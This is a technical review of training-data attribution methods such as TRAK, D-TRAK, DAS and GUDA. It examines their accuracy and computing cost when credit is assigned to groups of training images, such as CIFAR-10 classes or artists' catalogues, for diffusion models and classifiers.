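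Masking also occurs in real data. In a set of 65,539 measurements of gene activity in mice, removing 172 changes the slope between two genes from 0.536 to slightly below zero. The summed methods failed to reverse the sign even when Huang and colleagues let them remove 656. Huang and colleagues also thinned a set of house prices from Ames, Iowa, until three houses with pools made up about 1% of it. Those three houses determined the sign of the relationship between pool area and price, and both methods failed again. The summed methods succeeded on several other real data sets.

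These failures are compatible with the high correlations that Koh and colleagues found. There are more than 10²³ ways to choose ten points out of 1,010, so a method can rank most groups well and still miss the one with the largest effect. Dividing credit between a few known catalogues doesn't require searching through all possible groups. But if a catalogue's works were similar to each other and unlike anything else in the training data, as the ten distant points were, its summed score would be far too low.

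Hu and colleagues also question using the LDS to compare attribution methods. Because the LDS adds up scores, a higher LDS may mean only that a method fits the additivity assumption better.

### Removing harmful images with TRAK

TRAK scores have worked well for choosing which images to delete. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues trained classifiers to tell whether a celebrity in a photograph was young or old (*Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection*, NeurIPS 2024). The training data contained too few old women and young men, so the classifier partly relied on gender. Its accuracy on its worst subgroup was only 56.7%.

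The D3M method averages each training image's TRAK scores over the validation images in each subgroup, giving more weight to subgroups with a higher loss. It then removes every training image with a negative weighted score, meaning the image is expected to make the classifier worse where it already does badly. Retraining on the remaining images raised the worst subgroup's accuracy to 75.6%, compared with 68.5% after deleting images at random until all subgroups were the same size. D3M removed about 10,000 of the 50,000 training images, while random deletion removed 30,000. D3M also improved the worst subgroup's accuracy on two other image tasks and on MultiNLI.

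Retraining confirmed that this succeeded on a large set of images, but the task is easier than measuring each group's contribution. D3M only has to identify roughly which images do harm, and the total of their scores can be wrong by a large factor without changing which images it deletes.

Jain and colleagues also tested coherent groups. They averaged the scores of images with the same age label and another shared attribute, then removed the five groups with the most negative averages, including "young" people with grey hair and "old" people with bushy eyebrows. The worst subgroup's accuracy rose to 68.4%. Many of the removed images had wrong labels, such as platinum blond hair marked as grey. The mean score had therefore identified harmful groups, although the experiment didn't test whether it ranked them correctly.

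Choosing which training examples to keep is riskier than choosing which to delete. When Heo and colleagues trained small networks only on the images with the highest first-order scores, the networks did worse than ones trained on random images.

### When the sum ranks groups correctly

The error in a group's summed score depends less on the group's size than on the share of the information that only the group provides. A random quarter of a large data set provides about a quarter of the curvature in every direction, so for a quadratic loss its summed score needs a correction factor of only about 1.33. The ten distant points make up just 1% of their data set but need a factor of about 26. The sum should therefore rank random groups of equal size well, but may not do so for coherent groups.

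The size of a group matters more when its members are similar. As with the ninety identical numbers, the sum's error is small when we remove only a few similar members and becomes severe as we remove the last of them. A sum may therefore rank small parts of several catalogues correctly but rank the whole catalogues wrongly.

The type of model matters too. Sums are less accurate for a neural network because its features change and its per-example scores are less accurate. The datamodel results show that sums can still work for a neural network when the removed sets are small and the scores come from hundreds of thousands of retrained models. Attributing a generated picture to a CIFAR-10 class with TRAK or D-TRAK is harder in all these respects, because the model is a large neural network, the scores come from gradients, and each group is coherent and contains a tenth of the data.

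## What scoring every example costs when the question is about groups

Ranking the ten CIFAR-10 classes for a picture takes ten numbers. Getting them by adding up TRAK or D-TRAK scores requires first computing 50,000 scores, one for each training image. Much of that work is unnecessary if only the totals matter.

### Counting the work

TRAK has a preparation stage and a query stage. In the preparation stage, it computes a gradient for every training example, projects each gradient to k dimensions, and builds and inverts the k × k matrix ΦᵀΦ. It repeats this for every trained model it uses. In the query stage, it computes the gradient for the new picture, projects it the same way, and takes the inner product of the result with each training example's stored vector.

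For a diffusion model, each gradient is averaged over noise levels. With 10 levels, 50,000 images require 500,000 forward and backward passes, and with 100 levels, five million. Zheng and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 model for 200 epochs, or ten million passes, so preparing D-TRAK with 100 levels takes half as many passes as training did. With 1,000 levels, it would take five times as many as training, which they call unrealistic.

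Each pass takes longer in TRAK and D-TRAK than in training, because they need a separate gradient for each image, while training computes one combined gradient for a whole batch. Murata and colleagues needed almost 24 hours to prepare D-TRAK with 10 noise levels. At their training speed, 500,000 passes would have taken about six minutes. Most of the difference presumably comes from computing the gradients separately and projecting them. The CIFAR-10 model that Zheng and colleagues used has 35.7 million parameters, so projecting a gradient to 32,768 dimensions uses a matrix with about 1.2 trillion entries. Storing that matrix would take 4.7 TB, so software has to generate it in pieces or use a structured matrix that needs fewer operations.

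Training extra models can take even more compute. Park and colleagues expect it to account for most of the total for large models. With few groups, this makes TRAK hard to justify on compute alone. Training twenty classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10 processes as much data, over the same number of epochs, as training one classifier on everything plus ten that each lack one class. We could therefore use LOGO retraining to measure each class's effect with no more training than TRAK needs to estimate it. Zheng and colleagues avoid the extra training by using only the model they want to explain.

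The comparison changes when there are many groups. A music service with 100,000 artists would have to retrain 100,000 models for LOGO, but scoring every track takes the same amount of compute whether there are ten artists or 100,000.

### What has to be stored

A projected gradient with 32,768 values of 4 bytes each takes up 131 KB. For 50,000 images, the gradients take up about 6.6 GB per model, which fits on a laptop, and 131 GB for twenty models. For a training set of 400 million images, they take up about 52 TB per model.

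The matrix ΦᵀΦ takes another 4.3 GB at this size. It doesn't grow with the number of images, but doubling k quadruples it. This is awkward because a larger k usually makes the scores more accurate, as *LoRIF* points out.

Every query has to read all the stored vectors, which takes almost three hours for 52 TB at 5 GB per second. Search software can find the highest-scoring images faster, without computing every inner product, but that doesn't help with the total for a class, which includes the low scores too.

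### Adding the gradients first

We can avoid most of this storage by summing gradients before scoring. As with the influence function, a group's summed score depends only on the sum of its members' projected gradients. For ten classes, we store ten vectors, which take 1.3 MB instead of 6.6 GB, and the result is identical apart from rounding. Projection is also linear, so we can sum the full gradients and project once per class. An ordinary training step already computes such a sum for each batch.

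This works for D-TRAK with a single model. It also works for a single TRAK classifier, because the gradient of f multiplied by the residual is the negative of the training loss gradient. The full version of TRAK is harder to rearrange, because it averages the residuals separately and applies the soft threshold to individual scores. DAS also needs individual scores, because it squares each one.

The matrix ΦᵀΦ is another obstacle, because it is the sum of φ(zᵢ)φ(zᵢ)ᵀ over all examples, and we can't recover it from the sum of the gradients. One solution is to compute the projected gradients one at a time, add each φ(zᵢ)φ(zᵢ)ᵀ to a running total for the matrix and each φ(zᵢ) to a running total for its group, and then discard the gradient. For 400 million images and ten groups, this would reduce the storage from 52 TB to about 4.3 GB without changing the summed estimate. But the software would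 still have to compute 400 million separate gradients.

### Generalized Group Data Attribution

Ley, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Group Data Attribution*, avoid computing a separate gradient for each example. They divide the training data into non-overlapping groups and treat each group as one large example, whose loss is the sum of its members' losses. In the influence function and in TracIn, the group's gradient replaces the gradients of its members.

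For TRAK, they also replace the matrix. Their version adds up one product for each group:

$$\hat F^{\text{batched}}=\sum_{S}\Big(\sum_{i\in S}\nabla\ell(z_i)\Big)\Big(\sum_{i\in S}\nabla\ell(z_i)\Big)^{\top}.$$

This is a new approximation, and Ley and colleagues expect it to be good only if the gradients within a group point in similar directions. If two images in a group have exactly opposite gradients, both contribute to the original matrix, but they cancel in the batched one. If m images have the same gradient, the batched matrix contains m times too much curvature in that direction. This doesn't distort a ranking if all groups have the same size and similar alignment. But with catalogues of 10 and 1,000 works, it exaggerates the curvature in the larger catalogue's direction 100 times more than in the smaller one's, which lowers the larger catalogue's score.

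If the groups were the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the matrix would be a sum of only ten such products and would describe curvature in at most ten directions, while the projected gradients have 32,768 dimensions. It would be safer to build the matrix from many small batches of similar images and use the class totals only for the gradients.

Ley and colleagues chose their groups to suit the calculation, clustering training examples by the gradient of the loss with respect to a late layer's activations, in groups of up to 1,024. These clusters worked better than random groups. The most important random groups of 64 contained roughly equal numbers of helpful and harmful examples, while the most important cluster of 64 contained only helpful ones. An artist's catalogue or a supplier's files may be more mixed than these clusters.

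Reported speed-ups are up to 10 to 50 times. In the tests, computing a gradient took about as long for a batch as for one example, so larger groups meant less work. The advantage stops growing once a group no longer fits in one batch. With batches of 256, for example, a CIFAR-10 class still needs 20 batches.

Ley and colleagues tested how grouping affects accuracy by deliberately mislabelling some training examples and measuring how quickly each method found them. A score of 1 is ideal, and random search scores about 0.5. The table shows their results for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Of the two influence functions, one approximates the inverse curvature with the Fisher matrix and the other with an iterative method called LiSSA.

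| Method | Score, single examples | Score, groups of 64 | Score, groups of 256 | Seconds, single examples | Seconds, groups of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.700 | 0.705 | 0.707 | 558 | 24 |
| Influence function (Fisher) | 0.630 | 0.573 | 0.569 | 497 | 35 |
| Influence function (LiSSA) | 0.656 | 0.678 | 0.685 | 835 | 447 |
| TRAK | 0.501 | 0.482 | 0.497 | 1,814 | 188 |

Grouping barely affected TracIn here, but made the Fisher version clearly worse. LiSSA became slightly more accurate, but its speed less than doubled because most of its time goes into approximating the inverse. On handwritten digits, TracIn's accuracy held steady up to groups of 64, then fell from 0.642 to 0.529 at 256. For a language model that predicted whether a sentence answered a question, the Fisher version's accuracy fell from 0.667 with single examples to 0.508 with groups of 256.

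TRAK was no better than chance at any group size, so these results can't show how much grouping harms it. Ley and colleagues suggest that ten models may have been too few. They also projected the gradients to only 16 to 64 dimensions, far fewer than Park and colleagues used, which may have hurt TRAK more than the small number of models did.

In another test, they deleted the least important half of CIFAR-10 and retrained. Accuracy was 84.4% when they chose images by their individual TracIn scores and 90.7% when they deleted whole groups of about 1,024 images. They don't compare these results with deleting images at random, so the gain may not come from grouping itself. Deleting by individual score may remove too many images of certain kinds, and a cruder choice could keep the training set more varied.

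None of these tests compares a group's estimated effect with the result of retraining without that group. Matching per-example methods perfectly wouldn't make the estimates accurate, because Ley and colleagues derive the same first-order formula for a group that Koh and colleagues used. Grouping computes the sum with much less computation but still leaves out the same interactions between examples.

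### Compressing the gradients

*GraSS* (Hu, Melkonian and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps the individual gradients and compresses them with less computation. It first discards most of a gradient's entries, either at random or with a mask trained to preserve the attribution scores. It then adds each remaining entry, with a random sign, to one position in a much shorter vector. This takes far fewer operations than ordinary random projection, which adds a multiple of every gradient entry to every position in the shorter vector.

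In a test of TRAK on the cats and dogs of CIFAR-10, with gradients compressed to 8,192 dimensions, the structured projection in TRAK's own software took 82 seconds and gave a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.475. GraSS with a random mask took 0.4 seconds and gave 0.455. For a model that generates piano music, the time fell from 270 seconds to 2.7, but the LDS fell further, from 0.401 to 0.341.

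These times cover only the compression. On a language model with eight billion parameters, a version of GraSS for linear layers compressed about 74,000 tokens (pieces of text) per second, compared with 27,000 for LoGra, an earlier method. But the whole preparation stage sped up by only about 17%, from roughly 7,400 tokens per second to 8,700, because computing the gradients took most of the time. Even instantaneous compression would make preparation less than 40% faster than with LoGra. With GraSS, preparing one billion tokens would still take about 32 hours on a single GPU.

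Hu and colleagues also note that GraSS exploits the many zeros in individual gradients, and that these disappear when the gradients in a batch are added together. GraSS would therefore lose some of its advantage if combined with batching, which would also leave far fewer gradients to compress.

Storage requirements have fallen more than computing time. *LoRIF* approximates each layer's table of projected gradients as the product of a column and a row, or the sum of a few such products. The simplest version, used in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), stores 64 numbers per layer for each document instead of 1,024. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) describes a method that uses less than 16 KB per example and is competitive with methods that use more than 100 times as much storage. At 16 KB each, 400 million examples would need about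 6.4 TB. These results are for language models, and gradients from image generators may not compress as well.

Scoring only a few members of each group takes less computation. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) estimates a data source's influence by averaging over at most five representative documents, and treats the result as one signal among several. Five may be far too few when a group's effect consists of many small contributions. If the scores in a catalogue have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, the average of five randomly chosen works has a standard error of about 0.45. Reducing that error to 0.02 would take 2,500 works.

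### Using the same scores for other groups

The clear advantage of per-example scores over group totals is that we can regroup them later with almost no computation. The 50,000 scores for one picture take up only 200 KB. We can add them up by class now and by photographer or licence later, and an image can belong to several groups at once. If we also keep the projected gradients, we can do the same for pictures generated later.

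Models retrained without a group can only be used to attribute outputs to the groups that were left out. The ten reduced models that Murata and colleagues trained can be used to attribute any new picture to the ten classes but not to photographers, and the same is true of models that have unlearned a class. The images in the UnlearnCanvas data can be grouped by 60 styles or by 20 kinds of object. Attributing outputs to both styles and objects by LOGO takes 80 reduced models, and covering every combination of style and object takes another 1,200. One set of per-example scores covers all of these groupings, though each group's total includes any interaction error from summing the scores.

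If we know roughly what people will ask, we could compromise by storing one summed gradient for each combination of style and object. This takes about 157 MB for 1,200 combinations, compared with 3.1 GB for the 24,000 individual images. Adding the sums for any style or object gives its total. But if an artist later withdraws three paintings, or asks which works account for the catalogue's score, we need the individual gradients or another pass through the data.

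## TRAK and D-TRAK against similarity baselines on CIFAR-10 and other image data

Per-example scores take hours to compute, while comparing image embeddings takes less than a minute, so the scores are worth computing only if they attribute pictures better than embedding similarity does. Murata and colleagues compared the two approaches on the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Their model was an unconditional diffusion model, so the class labels served only to divide the training images into groups. The reference was the LOGO ranking of the classes for each of the 2,048 generated pictures.

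### Results for ten classes

Murata and colleagues summed the TRAK and D-TRAK scores in each class but averaged the DAS scores, a difference that doesn't affect the ranking here. For the similarity baseline, they averaged the CLIP embeddings of 100 training images from each class and ranked the classes by how close their averages were to the generated image's embedding. They also tested their own method, GUDA, which fine-tunes the full model to forget one class at a time and then compares ELBOs as LOGO does. They ran GUDA with two forgetting techniques, ReTrack and ESD.

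| Method | Top-1 | MRR | NDCG@3 | Top-3 | Spearman | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUDA (ReTrack) | 0.727 | 0.798 | 0.677 | 0.475 | 0.265 | 2.0 |
| DAS | 0.716 | 0.794 | 0.675 | 0.473 | 0.267 | 35.4 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.662 | 0.755 | 0.646 | 0.462 | 0.246 | under 0.02 |
| GUDA (ESD) | 0.619 | 0.732 | 0.634 | 0.457 | 0.241 | 1.6 |
| D-TRAK | 0.609 | 0.731 | 0.639 | 0.466 | 0.258 | 30.5 |
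| TRAK | 0.118 | 0.313 | 0.317 | 0.313 | 0.030 | 31.0 |
| Random ranking | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0 | |

The times cover preparation and all 2,048 pictures on one GPU. LOGO retraining took 208 hours. GUDA is about 100 times faster because forgetting a class takes 20 epochs, while training a model from scratch takes 2,400.

GUDA with ReTrack found the top class most often, but its lead over DAS was about 22 of 2,048 images. That gap is about 0.01, roughly the standard error of each Top-1 figure. DAS found the top class for about 110 more images than CLIP similarity did, a difference that is harder to explain by the choice of images. D-TRAK found the top class less often than CLIP similarity but did slightly better on Top-3 overlap and Spearman correlation.

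Murata and colleagues don't report a noise ceiling, so we can't tell how close any of these methods comes to the best possible score. However, GUDA and DAS agree with the ELBO reference more often than the reference based on direct likelihood estimates does, which agrees with it 68% of the time.

### The same methods against the likelihood reference

Murata and colleagues also scored every method against the likelihood reference, which uses the same retrained models. They averaged the likelihood estimates over five random seeds.

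| Method | Top-1 | NDCG@3 | Top-3 | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUDA (ReTrack) | 0.645 | 0.618 | 0.435 | 0.187 |
| DAS | 0.639 | 0.630 | 0.459 | 0.236 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.588 | 0.599 | 0.445 | 0.204 |
| D-TRAK | 0.566 | 0.610 | 0.462 | 0.260 |
| TRAK | 0.112 | 0.322 | 0.324 | 0.057 |

GUDA's lead over DAS shrinks to about 12 images, and DAS now has the better NDCG@3, Top-3 overlap and Spearman correlation. D-TRAK has the highest Spearman correlation, while GUDA's falls below that of CLIP similarity. GUDA may have had an advantage under the first reference because both compute the ELBO at the same noise levels, so errors in the ELBO could affect both in the same way.

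D-TRAK seems to provide more information about the other nine classes than one would expect from its Top-1 score. A method that found the top class as often as D-TRAK does under the ELBO reference, 61% of the time, but otherwise ordered the classes at random would have a Spearman correlation of about 0.15, compared with D-TRAK's 0.258. The same calculation for GUDA gives 0.19, compared with its actual 0.265. When D-TRAK misses the top class, it also tends to rank that class higher than the other methods do when they miss. The average reciprocal rank of the top class on missed pictures is 0.31 for D-TRAK, 0.28 for CLIP similarity and 0.26 for GUDA. Ranking the missed class at random from second to tenth would give 0.21.

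These differences matter little for finding the main source of a picture and more for dividing credit among several classes, although even the best Spearman correlations here are low.

### Whether adding up scores is to blame

Murata and colleagues conclude that per-example methods "do not scale efficiently to group attribution", either conceptually or computationally. As evidence, they note that D-TRAK and TRAK did worse than similarity on CIFAR-10. But DAS also scores one training image at a time, and it did better than similarity on every measure in both tables. Treating the class as a unit does not guarantee a better result either, since GUDA with ESD forgets whole classes but found the top class less often than CLIP similarity did.

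TRAK's near-chance result is weak evidence against adding up per-example scores, because D-TRAK adds up its scores in the same way and found the top class for 61% of the pictures. The two methods differ mainly in the function whose gradient they use, so the problem is probably TRAK's individual scores. Murata and colleagues suspect that influence functions adapt poorly to unconditional generators.

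Two settings may have made TRAK's result considerably worse. Murata and colleagues used only 10 noise levels and the final parameters, while in tests by Zheng and colleagues, TRAK did much better with 100 levels and often with an earlier checkpoint. Using 100 levels would, however, take ten times as many gradient computations.

The constant that regularises the curvature matrix can matter as much as the choice of method. DAS found the top class for 71.6% of pictures with a constant of 0.01 and 71.5% with 0.001, but 29.3% with 0.1. A user with no retrained models to check against might easily have chosen 0.1 and concluded that DAS was far worse than similarity.

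Murata and colleagues also tried several constants for D-TRAK and TRAK, but they report how the constants compared only for DAS. They used 1,000 for D-TRAK. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (2024) uses 500 for D-TRAK, with the same projection dimension. These values aren't directly comparable, because the right constant depends on the size of the gradients. D-TRAK might do better on CIFAR-10 with a constant chosen for that model.

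GUDA needs tuning too. Its Top-1 agreement fell from 0.727 to 0.610 with 10 epochs of forgetting instead of 20, and to 0.520 with a tenth of the usual weight on forgetting. Agreement changed little between 20 and 50 epochs, or when the number of neighbouring images in the ReTrack calculation varied from 1 to 50. Murata and colleagues compared settings for GUDA and DAS on the same images they used in the main experiment, which probably favours both methods slightly.

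### Ten images instead of five thousand

The result also depended on how the DAS scores were combined. The mean over all 5,000 images in a class gave the highest Top-1 agreement, 0.716, compared with 0.693 for the mean of the ten highest scores, 0.655 for the median and 0.625 for the single highest score. But the mean of the ten highest scores gave the best Top-3 overlap (0.480) and Spearman correlation (0.278).

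Ten images out of 5,000 are nearly enough to rank the classes as well as DAS does. This helps explain why a per-example method can work here despite the errors a sum can contain. If a deer picture has a few very high-scoring training images and most of them are deer, the method finds the right class even if the other 4,990 scores are inaccurate. For the same reason, ranking the classes well doesn't show that the total for a class is the right size. DAS also squares its scores, which gives the largest ones more weight in the mean. Murata and colleagues did not test summing the changes in the prediction before squaring them.

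Computing time is a better argument against per-example methods, at least for ten groups. After preparation, DAS took 11.6 seconds per picture and GUDA took 1.6. But GUDA's time grows with the number of groups, because forgetting each class took about 6.7 minutes and computing the ELBO of all 2,048 pictures took about 5 minutes per model. At these rates, GUDA would take as long as DAS with about 180 groups.

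### Images in the wrong group

Real catalogues contain errors, so Murata and colleagues also tested groups with some images misplaced. They moved 250 randomly chosen images from each class into other groups, so each group kept its size but 5% of its images came from other classes. They retrained the ten reduced models with these new groups and repeated the comparison, leaving out TRAK.

| Method | Top-1, original groups | Top-1, noisy groups |
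|---|---|---|
| GUDA (ReTrack) | 0.727 | 0.673 |
| DAS | 0.716 | 0.666 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.662 | 0.606 |
| D-TRAK | 0.609 | 0.581 |

The ranking stayed the same, and D-TRAK declined the least. Some of the decline may come from the reference. The model trained without the deer group still had 250 deer photographs, now in other groups, in its training data. This probably made the effect of removing the group smaller and harder to distinguish from seed noise.

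The test also required a second set of ten reduced models, so the order of the methods doesn't depend on a single set of training runs. The gap between GUDA and DAS is still too small to interpret.

### Artistic styles are harder than classes

For the second experiment, Murata and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 60 artistic styles and used 16 of them as the groups to rank. Each style in the UnlearnCanvas data has 400 images covering the same 20 subjects, such as dogs, towers and waterfalls, so a picture's subject doesn't indicate its style. The prompts described each style without naming it. For example, one prompt for the Abstractionism style asked for an artwork of architecture that was "energetic, impasto, vertical". The model generated 320 pictures, 20 for each of the 16 styles.

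| Method | Top-1 | MRR | Top-3 | Spearman | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUDA | 0.456 | 0.582 | 0.405 | 0.239 | 8.9 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.338 | 0.467 | 0.291 | 0.117 | under 0.02 |
| Forgetting the picture | 0.047 | 0.214 | 0.249 | 0.147 | 158.6 |
| Random ranking | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0 | |

LOGO fine-tuning took 46 hours, so GUDA was only about five times faster here. The method in the third row, which makes the model unlearn the generated image, comes from *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*.

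GUDA's lead over CLIP similarity is much clearer for styles, where it is 38 of 320 pictures, than for classes. The lead persisted when Murata and colleagues changed how GUDA chooses a replacement for the forgotten style. Choosing the replacement style uniformly at random gave a Top-1 agreement of 0.447, and deleting the style words from the prompt gave 0.400.

However, GUDA and the reference both use the prompt as well as the picture, while the CLIP baseline uses only the picture. The baseline lacks useful information because the prompts contain words from the same vocabulary that described each style during training. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* lists several other similarity baselines that could have been used, including CLIP text features, image features from the self-supervised networks DINO and DINOv2, and versions of CLIP and DINO trained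 specifically for attribution. A better similarity baseline might close some of the gap.

Murata and colleagues also report NDCG@3 values of 0.734 for GUDA, 0.672 for CLIP similarity and 0.588 for forgetting the picture. The formula they give can't produce 0.588 for a method with such low Top-1 and Top-3 scores. Random rankings of 16 styles would average about 0.19 under that formula, but about 0.56 if each place were worth one point less than the place above it. The calculation probably used this simpler scale, on which 0.588 is close to chance.

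The experiment with styles is weak evidence against per-example methods in general, because Murata and colleagues did not test TRAK, D-TRAK or DAS on it. The one per-example method they tested had to run separately for each generated picture, which took about 29 minutes each time, and they applied it to only 20 of the 400 training images in each style. They estimate that using all 400 would have taken over 3,000 hours. This running time is a serious practical limitation of the method, but its poor accuracy may partly come from using so few images from each style.

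### Crediting contributors for a whole model

In *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2024), who are not the team that developed DAS, compared summed scores with similarity. They asked how much each contributor affects a property of everything the model generates, rather than how to explain one picture.

The experiments used three models and measured a different property of each one's output. The first model was trained on 10,000 photographs from 20 classes of CIFAR-100, with each class standing for one contributor. The property measured was the Inception Score, which is high when a classifier assigns each generated picture to a class with high confidence and the pictures cover many classes. The second was trained on portraits of 50 celebrities, and the property was the demographic diversity of the generated faces. The third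 was Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on 5,000 Post-Impressionist paintings by 258 artists, and the property was the 90th percentile of a predicted aesthetic score over 50 generated pictures.

Lin, Lu and colleagues ran an LDS test with subsets made of whole contributors, so it tests attribution to coherent groups. For each data set, they trained models on 100 random halves of the contributors and checked how well each method predicted the property. To score a contributor with TRAK or D-TRAK, they summed the scores of that contributor's images. For the similarity baselines, they took either the average or the maximum similarity over the images.

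| Method | CIFAR-20 | Celebrities | Artists |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| D-TRAK | 0.11 | −0.27 | 0.11 |
| CLIP similarity, average | −0.21 | −0.32 | −0.07 |
| CLIP similarity, maximum | 0.11 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Pixel similarity, maximum | −0.32 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Leave-one-contributor-out retraining | 0.31 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| Shapley estimate | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

The paper's main text gives 0.06 for average CLIP similarity on CIFAR-20, but its appendix gives −0.21. The main-text value is probably a copying mistake, because it is identical to another method's, including the margin of error. The table above uses the appendix value.

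Neither summed scores nor similarity worked reliably. Lin, Lu and colleagues conclude that adding up scores based on the diffusion loss is not enough to credit contributors for such properties. The scores estimate influence on individual pictures, and a contributor can strongly influence typical pictures without improving the property. This may be why D-TRAK's result for celebrities is clearly negative. Faces that resemble the majority could influence many generated pictures yet make the model less diverse. The celebrities with the highest estimated Shapley values tended to belong to smaller demographic clusters.

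For the artists, averaging the predicted aesthetic scores of each artist's paintings gave 0.25, better than any of the similarity or gradient methods. This baseline uses no information about the model, but it measures the right property.

Retraining without one contributor also failed on two of the three data sets, even though it directly measures the effect of removing each group. Removing one of the 258 artists removes only about 19 paintings on average, so the effect on the aesthetic score is probably small compared with the noise from training and from generating only 50 pictures. Adding up per-example scores therefore can't fully explain why TRAK and D-TRAK scored low in this test.

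The Shapley estimate did much better, although it averages over combinations of contributors, which suits it to a test on random combinations. To reduce computing time, Lin, Lu and colleagues removed many of the model's parameters, then briefly fine-tuned the smaller model on each combination instead of training from scratch. On eight GPUs, this took less than a day per data set, compared with 4 to 17 days for full retraining.

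They also retrained each model without the 40% of contributors that a method ranked highest. On CIFAR-20, the Inception Score fell by 23% with the Shapley ranking, 17% with leave-one-out and 15% with CLIP similarity. For the artists, removing D-TRAK's top contributors raised the aesthetic score by 0.6%, while removing the Shapley ranking's lowered it by 1.9%.

### Similarity and the predictions of classifiers

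Similarity has also done well at explaining the predictions of image classifiers. Park and colleagues compared TRAK with existing methods, including the similarity of image representations, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and concluded that TRAK offered a much better balance of accuracy and computing time. Singla, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images*, challenged this conclusion using features from a network pretrained by self-supervision, on images without labels. Their method doesn't use the classifier it is explaining.

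On both data sets, Singla and colleagues found that these features rivalled or outperformed the leading attribution methods while using a fraction of the computing time and memory. They conclude that visually similar training images have the most influence on a prediction, contrary to earlier work. This conclusion is about individual images, so it doesn't establish that adding up similarities would correctly measure the effect of removing a whole class.

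The features used in a similarity search matter a great deal. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* describes an embedding trained to reproduce the rankings of a slow attribution method based on unlearning. This combines the speed of a similarity search with information about the model, but the embedding can also learn the slow method's mistakes.

### Comparing patches instead of whole pictures

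*Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* proposes a similarity method based on the formula for a diffusion model's best possible noise prediction, given a finite training set. This prediction depends on a weighted average of the training images, with the most weight on those closest to the noisy image. A model that followed the formula exactly would only reproduce its training images. Applying the formula to small patches instead allows new combinations, such as legs from one photograph and grass from another.

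The method, called NDA, adds noise to the generated picture and compares each of its patches with every patch in the training images. At noise level t, a training patch u receives the weight

$$w_t(u)=\frac{\exp\!\big(-\lVert x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,u\rVert^2/\,2(1-\bar\alpha_t)\big)}{\sum_{v}\exp\!\big(-\lVert x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,v\rVert^2/\,2(1-\bar\alpha_t)\big)}.$$

Here xₜ is the noisy patch from the generated picture, v runs over all training patches, and ᾱₜ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. For each patch of the generated picture, NDA adds up the 100 largest weights from each training image. It then adds these totals over all positions and averages over five noise levels. It also compares patches at half the resolution to capture larger structures.

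The table gives the LDS on generated pictures. CIFAR-2 contains 5,000 images from two CIFAR-10 classes, and CelebA contains photographs of faces.

| Method | CIFAR-2 | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Pixel similarity | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| NDA | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| TRAK, 10 noise levels | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| D-TRAK, 10 noise levels | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

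NDA did much better than CLIP similarity and came fairly close to D-TRAK without using the model. The comparison with TRAK understates TRAK's performance, because it used only 10 noise levels. Zheng and colleagues reported that TRAK with 100 levels had an LDS of 0.16 on CIFAR-2 and 0.10 on CIFAR-10, so it would tie with NDA on CIFAR-2 and beat it on CIFAR-10.

In another test, the researchers removed the 1,000 highest-scoring training images for each picture and retrained the model. On CIFAR-2, the median pixel distance between the original and regenerated pictures was 8.43 with NDA, 7.68 with D-TRAK and 6.68 with CLIP similarity. D-TRAK was slightly ahead of NDA when the researchers compared CLIP embeddings instead of pixels.

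NDA could be useful for groups because its weights for each patch add up to 1 over all training patches, so near-duplicates share credit instead of all scoring close to zero. If 200 photographs of a white horse match a patch equally well and nothing else does, each gets a weight of about 1/200 and together they get the full credit. But this total measures the group's share of the resemblance, not the effect of removing the group. If a second owner has 200 equally good matches, each owner gets half the credit, although removing either set alone might barely change the model. The published tests use random subsets and removals of the top-scoring images, so they don't show how well NDA ranks whole classes or catalogues.

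### Why resemblance works for visual classes

CLIP similarity did far worse than D-TRAK in the LDS tests on CIFAR-10, but it found the top class more often. Ranking the classes mainly requires recognising what a picture shows, such as a deer. This doesn't help predict how the outputs of models trained on different random halves of the data will differ, because every half contains about the same number of deer. To do well on the LDS, a method has to identify which deer photographs matter.

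The classes in CIFAR-10 are also defined by what the images show, which CLIP embeddings represent well. Averaging 100 images from a class removes much of the variation in background and pose. If the class that matters most to a generated picture is usually the class it depicts, similarity will usually identify it without any information about the model. Murata and colleagues don't report how often the two classes match. They could find out by labelling the generated pictures with an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and using the labels as another baseline.

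The formula behind NDA gives a reason to expect this. If a diffusion model's prediction depends most on the training images closest to the noisy picture, removing the deer images removes most of what matters for generating a deer. But the model can still learn legs or grass from other classes, so similarity to the whole picture is a poorer guide to which classes rank second and third.

Similarity is unreliable when a group's effect depends on something other than its appearance. Suppose a model trained without any deer photographs generates a deer-like animal from what it learned about horses and dogs. CLIP similarity would still attribute the picture to the deer photographs. Its scores don't depend on the model, so they can't show whether a model used a group at all.

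Average similarity also ignores the size of a group. Two catalogues of similar paintings, one with 1,000 works and the other with 10, can have the same average embedding and therefore the same score, although removing the larger one would probably have a much greater effect. Adding up similarities instead would favour large catalogues even if most of their works were irrelevant. Neither experiment by Murata and colleagues tests this.

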